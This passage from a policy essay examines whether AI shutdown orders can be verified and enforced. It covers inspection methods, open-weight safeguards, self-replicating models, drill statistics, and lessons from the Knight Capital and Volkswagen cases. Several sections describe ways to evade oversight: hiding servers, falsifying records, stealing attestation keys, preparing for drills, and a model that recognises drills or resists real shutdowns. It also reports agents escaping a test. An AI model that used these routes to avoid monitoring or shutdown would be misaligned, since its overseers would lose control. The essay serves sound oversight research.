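A network tap copies some of the data passing along a cable. When thousands of chips train a model together, they exchange enormous amounts of data, and an analyst can compare a sample with what the reported work should produce. A model running on one server, however, communicates mostly inside that server. Text coming out at 1,000 words a second would be only about six kilobytes a second, which would be easy to hide in ordinary traffic. Taps between individual chips would be more effective, but the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware around the chip.

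With recalculation, Calder would instead give inspectors confidential records of the requests its permitted models received and the answers they gave. The inspectors would rerun some of the requests on a computer they trusted and compare the results. They would have to allow for small differences, because chips can round numbers differently. They would also need other tests to catch records Calder had designed to fool them.

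Recalculating a random sample of recorded answers could be quite effective at detecting false records. Suppose Calder reports that a permitted model produced a million answers, but the forbidden model produced 1,000 of them. If inspectors could recognise every false entry they tested, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if Calder left those 1,000 answers out of the records, inspectors could recalculate every recorded answer and find nothing wrong.

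Inspectors would then have to rely on finding unexplained computing time. They could estimate how much work Calder's chips could have done and subtract the work Calder reported. A site with 10,000 servers will usually have some that are broken, idle or under repair, so a gap the size of one server wouldn't prove much.

A chip inventory would track chips from manufacture to destruction. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check random samples, and that owners of small numbers of chips could perhaps be exempt. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. If inspectors tried to locate a random 1% of four million chips, they would have only about an 8% chance of picking at least one of Calder's eight. For a 50% chance, they would have to check more than 300,000.

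Staff could report a hidden server that no instrument detects, if enough of them know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. With 100 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%, but with three people it is only about 6%. Calder would also choose the three people it trusted most. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a secret training project than to expose a single copy of a finished model.

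Whistleblower programmes are nevertheless among the methods a government could start using soonest, because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Better methods would help regulators check large AI projects, even if regulators still couldn't use them to find Calder's server.

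Baker and colleagues consider rules on computing that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. They are fairly optimistic that countries could eventually verify compliance with rules on large AI projects. But they acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale, and that such a deployment could hide within the sensors' margin of error. Their conclusion therefore doesn't mean that a regulator could verify a complete shutdown.

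### What inspectors could establish on site

The House draft gives the department several ways to verify that a company has complied, including on-site inspection. Inspection would probably be the most informative if the department could enter the building. An inspector could compare the servers in the racks with the register and the electricity readings, then choose some for closer examination. If Calder claimed that a server was running a permitted model, the inspector could capture its memory contents before anyone had time to restart it.

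That memory might also contain customers' private messages and trade secrets. Baker and colleagues propose examining sensitive material on a small "trusted cluster" that both sides help to secure. The inspectors would supply and protect the computers, and the company would control what information left the room. That information might be only whether the server had passed.

Inspectors could also check that a server has no room for the model. They could send it 1.1 terabytes of random data and have it calculate a hash of all the data and a fresh nonce. If the server keeps the random data in its chips' memory, only 28 gigabytes remain, far too little for the weights. The inspectors would need a quick answer, since Calder could otherwise store the data elsewhere and fetch it when needed. They would also have to repeat the check, because Calder could reload the model from a disk after they left.

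A more permanent solution would be to control where the weights can run. Baker and colleagues, citing Scher and Thiergart (2024), suggest that on-chip features and network taps might make it possible to contain a leading model even when it runs on a small scale. The weights would stay encrypted, and only chips with the right security features could decrypt them. A regulator could then look for places where the model could run, instead of searching every computer for a copy.

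Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use of attestation to protect a company's model from its own customers. A device first proves that it is running approved software, and the manufacturer's service then sends it the key to decrypt the model. To enforce a shutdown, an outside body that held part of this key could refuse to release it. Inspectors would still have to make sure that servers already running the model restarted and lost their copies of the key.

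This looks like the best available way to control small deployments, but it depends on the same attestation that WireTap and TEE.fail broke. If Calder stole a signing key, it could impersonate an approved server, receive the decryption key and save an unencrypted copy of the weights. Calder could also keep an unencrypted checkpoint from training. To prevent that, the outside body would have to be involved from the first checkpoint worth stealing, probably months before anyone knew whether the finished model was dangerous.

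## Copies the operator does not control

Even if Calder fully obeys a shutdown order, stopping its servers, sealing its stored weights and passing every inspection, copies of its model could still be running on computers it has never seen. Somebody else would have to switch those off.

| Where the copy is | Who could still stop it | How | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed customer's own machines | The customer, and sometimes the developer | The customer's controls, or a licence that needs renewal | The developer can't reach an isolated network |
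| A thief's machines | Police, or a cloud company that rents the thief its servers | Seize the servers or close the account | The thief may work for a foreign government |
| Anyone's computer, after the developer publishes the weights | Each person or company that runs a copy | Turn it off | Nobody has a list of the copies |
| A data centre abroad | The developer if it runs the service, otherwise the host country | The developer's own switch, or a local order | The host country may refuse |
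| Machines the model has copied itself onto | The machines' owners | Wipe the machines and cancel the passwords | The owners may not know it is there |

Licensed copies should be the easiest to stop, because the developer knows who has them. A bank might want the model on its own servers to keep its data in-house. The developer could supply encrypted weights and software that needs a new key every month, and stop the model by withholding the next key. An intelligence agency with an isolated network would probably reject that arrangement, and then only the agency could stop its copy.

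The U.S. House draft only partly addresses this problem. A company under an order would have to notify the model's other operators and users where practicable, but a customer that received the notice would have to act on it only if the bill also covered that customer. A government agency using a model for its own work would never meet the bill's revenue test. The developer could write a duty to stop into the licence contract, but suing a customer for ignoring it would take far longer than most emergencies last.

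A developer can do almost nothing to switch off a stolen copy of its model. The draft bill's list of incidents includes a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but not a person who steals them, so the developer might not even have to report the theft. A criminal who rented servers to run the model would leave an account and a payment record that police and the cloud company could use to find the copy, but a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre would leave no such records. The Secretary of Homeland Security could investigate abroad where the law allows, but would need the other country's help to turn off a server there.

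### Published weights and the Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act appears not to cover a company that only publishes weights. To be covered, a company must meet the $500 million revenue test, operate the technology, and offer it to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".

A download probably isn't a "similar mechanism". Courts usually read such a phrase in light of the examples before it, here an interface and a hosted service. Both keep the model on the company's computers, whereas a download hands over the model itself. A government lawyer could argue that a download page is also a hosted service, but the page hosts a file, not a working model. A publisher that gives its weights away may also earn no revenue from them, and if it doesn't run the model itself, it meets none of the three tests.

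The Secretary could try to cover publishers by rule, since the draft directs the Secretary to consider how companies make their weights available. But a covered company must be able to stop its technology from running, and no publisher can do that on someone else's computer. Such a rule would therefore amount to a ban on publishing expensive models. A ban might be the right policy for some of them, but changing a definition would be a strange way to impose it. California's SB 1047 avoided the problem by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled.

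Cloud companies that serve other people's open-weight models are a more practical target. The bill would already cover the largest of them, and an order could shut down the copies that are easiest to use, though not those that users run on their own servers.

Removing open-weight models would also take them away from defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The critic is probably right about hospitals, but in this case the victim relied on an open model to defend itself against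 a closed one.

### How long a hosted model stays ahead

Recent estimates all put open-weight models months behind the leading closed models. If the gap were years, a law could ignore open-weight models and still control the most dangerous abilities.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put the average gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

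The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be wider for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on short hacking tasks and matched one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. That is a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By 16 October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models, and Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind.

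These numbers could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that were also true of Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be closer to eight months.

So an order against a hosted model might keep a new ability away from most attackers for about half a year. That delay is worth having if people use it to repair their software and get the repairs to users quickly. GLM-5.3 has already turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Epoch AI reports that this cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. After that half year, a continuing ban would mostly hurt the hosted model's customers, since attackers could download a similar model.

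The lag matters much less if the aim is to stop an incident. When Calder's model is breaking into port computers, shutting it down helps the ports even if anyone can download an equally capable model, because that model isn't in their networks.

An order to cloud companies also becomes less effective over time, because people can run increasingly capable models at home without a cloud company. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the leading models within a year.

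### Safeguards that have to survive retraining

Because a developer can't recall published weights, some researchers try to make them safer before release. The usual method is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more on chosen examples.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent this with a method called TAR. It begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this with many simulated attacks. In simplified form, the program tries to minimise:

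a × (the attacker's success after fine-tuning) + b × (the damage to ordinary abilities)

The numbers a and b set how much each goal matters. Without the second part, the program could block every attack by filling the model with random numbers, which would make the model useless. The team tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

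Two other teams later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) then tested a TAR model alongside 20 others, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But even before any attack, the TAR model answered only about 18% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 45% for the same model without TAR, though some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

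All 21 models failed, including five with special defences. For each one, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while lowering the model's general knowledge score by no more than a tenth. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often claim their defences resist thousands of steps or more, while outside testers find that the best ones last several hundred.

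*Deep Ignorance* instead aimed to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. However, they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. No defence in the study survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant documents.

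Running ten thousand steps also costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with the skill and a suitable set of documents could reverse this safeguard for less than $100 of computing. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, then fine-tuned the models on the removed proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 for the largest model, which had three billion weights.

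*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It filtered individual tokens, rather than whole documents, out of the training data. In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the effect of the filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a leading method that removes knowledge after training.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to restore the medical knowledge of the largest model, which had about a billion weights, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. It might be greater still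 in a leading model, but nobody has shown that the trend continues at a thousand times the size. And 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens that model was originally trained on.

Even a perfect safeguard of this kind wouldn't be a kill switch, because the model would be ignorant of certain subjects but otherwise run normally. A copy that knew nothing about biological viruses could still break into port computers. The developer also has to choose the subjects before publishing the weights, so the safeguard can't cover dangers discovered later.

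A copy could be stopped remotely only if something on the owner's computer checked for a shutdown order. The program that loads the weights could check a website for permission, but the owner could delete the check or use another program. A developer could perhaps train the model to work only when it receives a password that changes every month. The owner could try to remove that behaviour by fine-tuning, and the *TamperBench* results give little reason to think the behaviour would survive. A lock built into the chip would be harder to remove but would require new chips.

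### The argument from jurisdiction

LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes the British government's reason for rejecting a switch in September, that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". A model blocked in Britain does stay available elsewhere, especially if its weights are published. But the same argument would count against almost any national rule on a product that crosses borders.

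An order's reach also depends on whether it targets a data centre or the company that runs it. A British minister can't close a data centre in Virginia, but could order an American operator with staff and contracts in Britain to stop serving British users, wherever its servers are. If the operator refused, British networks could block the service, though some users would get around the block.

Supporters of a switch can also reply that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, run most of the leading models because few others can afford the computing. If the countries where those companies operate had compatible powers, a request from London might stop a hosted model almost everywhere. This argument is persuasive for training and for services with millions of users, but less so for a single copy on one server. Once an open-weight model matches a hosted model's abilities, stopping the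 hosted model no longer makes those abilities unavailable.

Because of the same concentration, Britain has little that it can switch off itself. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Kelly that dependence on foreign technology gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. Boost's company sells a British alternative, but customers share his concern. In a survey by the software company Proton, 74% of respondents feared losing access to services. Britain may also struggle to judge how dangerous a model is. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations and withheld it from AISI. British officials might therefore have to decide whether to block a model that their own experts had never tested.

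### A model that copies itself

A model could in principle escape its operator's control without a human stealing it. It would need to obtain money, computing power and a copy of its own weights, install the copy on new machines, and keep its access to them. AISI's RepliBench tasks test these skills separately. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best-performing models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep their access to the new machines.

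Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes rapid gains in these skills. AISI cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the early signs of autonomy appeared only in controlled experiments and that no model showed harmful behaviour spontaneously. These results are weak evidence about what the best models can do today, because they are about a year old and OpenAI's agents have since escaped from a test and broken into another company.

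A leading model would be hard to run on a laptop. A model like Calder's needs a server with eight expensive chips, and the server's owner is fairly likely to notice that somebody else is using it. Cloud companies could look for accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards. Smaller models could run undetected on many more machines.

Responders would also need to find every copy, since any copy they missed could make more. Suppose there are 100 copies and responders have an independent 95% chance of finding each one. They would probably miss about five, and their chance of finding all 100 would be only 0.6%.

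They would also have to work out where the agents came from. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution proved key to shaping the international response. If the agents belonged to a foreign country's army, for example, the officials might threaten retaliation, but the threat would be useless and dangerous if that country had lost control of them.

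### Measures of last resort

If copies had spread around the world and were about to cause a catastrophe, a government might consider acting against the infrastructure they run on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for RAND, examines three measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) summarises the study's conclusion that none of them is reliable and that the collateral damage could be catastrophic.

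The most violent option is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. The pulse would hit hospitals and water systems as well as data centres, and it might not disable a shielded server with its own generator. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

A global internet shutdown would be less destructive at first, but the internet has no central switch. Thousands of companies and governments run its networks, and many would have to act together. Copies already on a machine could keep running, while the people trying to remove them would lose their easiest way to communicate, as would hospitals, banks and food suppliers.

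The remaining option is to send specialised AI to find and disable the rogue copies. This could be more precise, but the defending system would need access to a large number of other people's computers. It might damage those computers, lose to the rogue copies, or itself become difficult to control. Somebody would also have to build and test it before the emergency.

### What an international arrangement would need

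Stopping a copy abroad without such measures requires the host country's help, which is much easier to get if the countries have agreed on the terms in advance. A workable arrangement would need at least the following:

- a common description of the models and incidents it covers, so that officials don't argue about definitions during an attack;
- a law in each country that lets a named office stop any model running there, whoever developed it;
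- contacts who answer at any hour and can confirm that a request is genuine;
- a way to share evidence about which model is responsible without revealing more secrets than necessary;
- checks before a company publishes the weights of a leading model, because no country could recall them afterwards;
- rules for restarting a model, and for rejecting requests that are really meant to hurt a competitor.

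Each country would also want proof that the others had complied, and inspectors can provide this much more easily for a large data centre than for a single server.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists loss of control, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in (a regime that nobody can remove) among the main sources of catastrophic risk. An arrangement could reduce one of these risks while increasing another. Allowing members to bomb a data centre that ignored a request could start a war. Giving one body a switch for every leading model would give enormous power to whoever captured that body. Leaving each switch with the host country is slower but avoids concentrating that power.

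Countries that refused to join could offer hosting to any operator that a member had shut down. Members could stop selling advanced chips to those countries, which would make it harder to train new models or serve millions of people. But this would do little to stop someone from running previously downloaded weights on a few dozen chips already in the country.

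## Testing and auditing the shutdown capability

An operator may have a written shutdown procedure, trained engineers and a list of its servers, and still be unable to stop its model when it needs to. A timed shutdown drill, in which staff use the real controls to stop a model or part of its service, can reveal this in advance.

### What a drill should measure

The time Calder reports for a drill depends on when it starts and stops the clock. The clock might start when the order arrives or only when an engineer types the first command. It might stop when the public website shows an error, or hours later, when the last server unloads the weights. By choosing a late start and an early finish, Calder could truthfully report ten minutes for a stop that took five hours. A drill should record the time of all four events. If an agent is breaking into port computers, the most important measure is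 the interval between the order's arrival and the agent's last action.

Finding out what kept running is harder, because staff will look in the places they already know about. An inspector could test the search by secretly starting 20 marked copies of the model before the drill, some in a research cluster and some at a cloud partner. If the stop reaches only 18 of them, it has probably missed some of the real copies too. This estimate is rough because there are so few marked copies. Even a procedure that misses a quarter of all copies would miss two or fewer of the 20 about 9% of the time.

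A drill that stops the model for a whole region also shows whether the fallback can take all of that region's users at once.

The drill should also test whether the company can act without the people usually in charge. It could start at 3 am on a Sunday, with the head of infrastructure at home and her phone off. If only two people can approve the stop and one is on a plane, Calder should learn this from a drill. Some drills should begin with an ambiguous alert instead of an order, because staff need to practice deciding to stop as much as they need to practice the commands. In June, OpenAI's on-call team saw a real warning and advised that the test could continue.

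Operators can rehearse the whole shutdown sequence when they retire old models, which they do regularly. Stopping a popular model just for practice would annoy customers and might hurt some of them, but rehearsing during a retirement adds almost no disruption. The rehearsal tests whether engineers can find and stop every copy. It is a poor test of the fallback, because customers have had months to move.

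### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a shutdown capability fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and each drill is independent of the others. The chance of n drills in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the worst capability that could plausibly have produced a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a series of tests this long would finish with no failures less than 5% of the time. The table uses the exact formula rather than the rule of three, which approximates the bound as 3 divided by the number of tests.

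| Drills in a row without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 month |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2½ years |
| 59 | 5% | About 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | About 25 years |

Thirty drills without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the shutdown capability fails at most 10% of the time. A company that claims 99% reliability needs 299. At one drill a month, that would take about 25 years, longer than any AI operator has been selling large language models. A single successful drill shows little more than that the switch can work.

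One failure among the 30 drills would raise the bound to about 15%. Calder would presumably fix the cause, but the other 29 drills tested the capability before the repair, so strictly speaking the count would start again. That gives the company a reason to call a failed drill a "learning exercise" and leave it out of the count. An auditor should therefore settle what counts as a failure before the drill begins.

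Calder could collect results faster by testing parts of the system. If it runs the model on 100 clusters and stops a different one each day, it will have 299 results in ten months. But these results are much less independent than the formula requires. All the clusters may use the same management software, so one bug could disable the stop on every cluster at once. Daily tests of single clusters also can't show what happens when engineers try to stop all 100 together.

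Timing drills gives more information than recording only a pass or fail. After 29 independent drills, there is a 95% chance that at least 90% of all stops under the same procedure would take no longer than the slowest drill. If the slowest drill took 40 minutes, Calder could reasonably promise a stop within 40 minutes nine times out of ten. That promise doesn't limit how long the remaining stops could take, which might matter to a hospital.

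### The chance of failure on demand

Safety engineers have a formula for devices that sit idle until an emergency, such as a valve that cuts off gas to a burning plant. The valve may rust shut without anybody noticing until the next test. If these hidden faults appear at a steady rate and every test finds them, then:

average chance of failure on demand ≈ rate of undetected failures × test interval ÷ 2

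The formula divides by two because a fault is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The formula works when the rate multiplied by the interval is small.

Suppose a hidden fault disables Calder's shutdown capability once every five years on average, a rate of 0.2 a year. With yearly tests, the chance that the capability fails when needed is about 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2, or 10%. With monthly tests, it is about 0.2 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or 0.8%.

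Most tests miss some faults. If Calder's monthly drill detects only 80% of faults, perhaps because it never includes the cloud partner, the other 20% accumulate. Over three years, the average chance of failure would be about 6.7% instead of 0.8%, and nearly all of it would come from faults the drill can't find. Calder would gain much more by adding the cloud partner to the drill than by running the same drill weekly.

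The formula gives a failure rate below 1% with monthly tests because it assumes the rate of hidden faults is already known. Proving such a failure rate from the tests alone would take 25 years. A valve manufacturer can estimate the rate of hidden faults from thousands of similar valves in service. Nobody has comparable records for AI shutdown capabilities, so the 0.2 in the example is invented, and any figure a company supplied today would be close to a guess.

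The assumption of a steady rate also fits software badly, because software doesn't wear out and most of its faults come from changes. An operator may change its routing software several times a week, add a cluster one month and add a cloud partner the next. A sensible operator would test the shutdown after every change that could affect it, and keep the monthly drills to catch faults from changes nobody thought were relevant.

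The calculation is even less reliable against an adversary who resists shutdown, because the formula assumes that faults are independent of emergencies. If Calder obeys drills but ignores real orders, the capability will work in 299 consecutive drills and fail at the first real order. The same is true of a model that interferes only with shutdowns it classifies as real. The statistics describe how well the capability works under drill conditions, and no number of drills can show how well it would work against an adversary who can tell a drill from a real shutdown.

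### A kill switch that the law already requires

Kill switches are already compulsory for financial firms that use algorithmic trading, in which software decides when to buy or sell and can send thousands of orders before a person has read one. Since January 2018, Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) has required investment firms to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order.

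The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national regulators that enforce this. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of connecting all its systems to one button, provided that a single decision can withdraw every order at once. This would be a good definition of a kill switch for AI too, since operators use many different systems and clouds.

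Other parts of the regulation cover the matters a drill should test:

- Compliance staff must be able to use the kill function themselves or reach somebody who can at any time.
- Firms must test their out-of-hours emergency contacts periodically.
- Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
- Every year, firms must test their continuity plans, which include a policy for using the kill function and arrangements for shutting algorithms down.
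- A yearly stress test must show that the kill function and other controls can cope with twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months.

The regulation also requires the system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. A similar limit could stop an AI agent after a certain number of failed logins, even if nobody had noticed them.

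The American market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and focuses more on preventing bad orders than on cancelling them. Brokers with direct access to a market must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. They must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

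The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of its software. The American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the failure in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to market, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and they never retested the function. The new code reused Power Peg's activation flag. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because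 it received no signal to stop.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and mentioned an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw an unusual position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

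Engineers then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers start Power Peg too. The SEC said that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under the market-access rule.

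Knight wanted to stop because it was losing a fortune every minute, and it had the technical means, since disconnecting a router from an exchange isn't difficult. But no one there knew that they were allowed, and expected, to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards. An AI operator whose engineers must establish the cause before stopping the model is in much the same position.

Knight's earlier reviews show the risk of relying on paperwork. Its compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule after listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, but it didn't ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that this wasn't the same as certifying that the controls complied, a difference he hadn't noticed.

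Testing can also go wrong. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend rehearsal of its disaster recovery plan using made-up data. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by adding an item to a checklist and did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders. An AI shutdown drill needs its own plan for returning to normal and someone to check that no test settings remain.

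### What supervisors have found since

Britain kept the European rules after leaving the Union. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms for the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate controls for checking orders before they reached the market, and their self-assessments had improved since a review in 2018. But some self-assessments skipped parts of the rules altogether. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, and some firms' lists of algorithms didn't state who was allowed to operate them. In the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the regulator disclosed that it had used attestations with two firms to make sure that they improved. (These are statements from a firm to its regulator and have nothing to do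 with signatures from a security chip.)

The FCA's published findings don't cover the kill function. The function may have worked well at every firm, or the FCA may have had more pressing concerns. The FCA read the firms' own assessments, requested data and held meetings, but its description of the review doesn't mention any attempt to use a kill switch. So there is little public evidence of how often these switches work, even years after the requirement took effect.

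European regulators reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024, after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes how firms implemented and managed them as "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA (2026) describes the briefing, which is not binding, as a response to differences in how countries supervised the rules.

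Two of its recommendations would suit AI operators. The first is that a firm should consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill switch logic or retraining a machine-learning component, and should watch for small adjustments that add up to a large untested change. The second is that a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. Calder's contract with its cloud partner could include the same right.

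### Where the comparison with AI holds

Knight's missed server closely resembles the copy that Calder's engineers forgot at a cloud partner. In both cases, one machine that differs from many supposedly identical ones can make the procedure fail. The European stress test might not have found Knight's fault, because firms must run it without affecting their live systems, and a separate test system would probably have had the right code on all its servers. AI operators will also be tempted to rehearse on a replica, but they should run at least some drills on the machines that serve customers.

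Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo completed trades, just as stopping a model doesn't undo what its agents have already done. By the time Knight stopped, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The comparison between trading firms and AI companies is weaker on outside evidence. Every order a trading firm sends goes to an exchange, which keeps its own record and can check whether a firm that claims to have stopped has done so. European firms must also reconcile their logs with trading venues' records. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable record of everything its models do, and the activity of a model running inside the company's own data centre doesn't have to pass through any outside gateway.

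Trading firms can also rehearse a shutdown at the weekend, when markets are closed, but a popular AI service has users at every hour. Trading software doesn't resist being shut down, and Knight's managers had every reason to turn theirs off. The trading rules were written to deal with careless firms, and they have a mixed record even there. They offer little guidance on an operator that profits from keeping its system running or a model that resists shutdown.

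### The car that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that deliberate cheating can defeat a well-designed test. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. The cars contained software, which engineers call a defeat device, that detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The emissions controls worked fully during the test, but the software reduced them on the road, where the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

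Researchers discovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving, partly because it hoped to show Europeans how clean American diesels were. The team drove the cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed near or below the limit on the road, so the equipment wasn't simply giving high readings.

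The team published its results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to the defeat device until September 2015. In between, it blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen finally admitted to the device because the regulators refused to approve the next year's models until it explained the discrepancy.

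An AI operator could cheat in a similar way without any clever software. If Calder knows that a drill is on 3 March, it can move a copy of the model to an unlisted cluster on 2 March. It could also keep a list of the accounts that inspectors use and cut those off first. The model might also contribute to the cheating if it recognised the drill.

The nearest equivalent of driving the car on the road is to check the model from outside, under ordinary conditions. An auditor could open accounts under names Calder doesn't know, in several countries and with several cloud companies, and have each one send a short message every minute, as Willison's script did during the Fable 5 suspension. Calder couldn't treat these accounts differently because it couldn't tell them from other customers' accounts. Any regulator could start doing this immediately, and it would cost very little.

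It works only for models that the public can use. For a model that Calder keeps for its own researchers, an auditor needs to be in the building.

### Who may audit an AI developer

Several American proposals would bring outside auditors into AI companies, but a law can require an audit without requiring anyone to test the shutdown capability.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Each body would propose its own plan for assessing risk, so one could require monthly shutdown drills while another required none. Since developers could choose between them, the stricter body might struggle to find customers.

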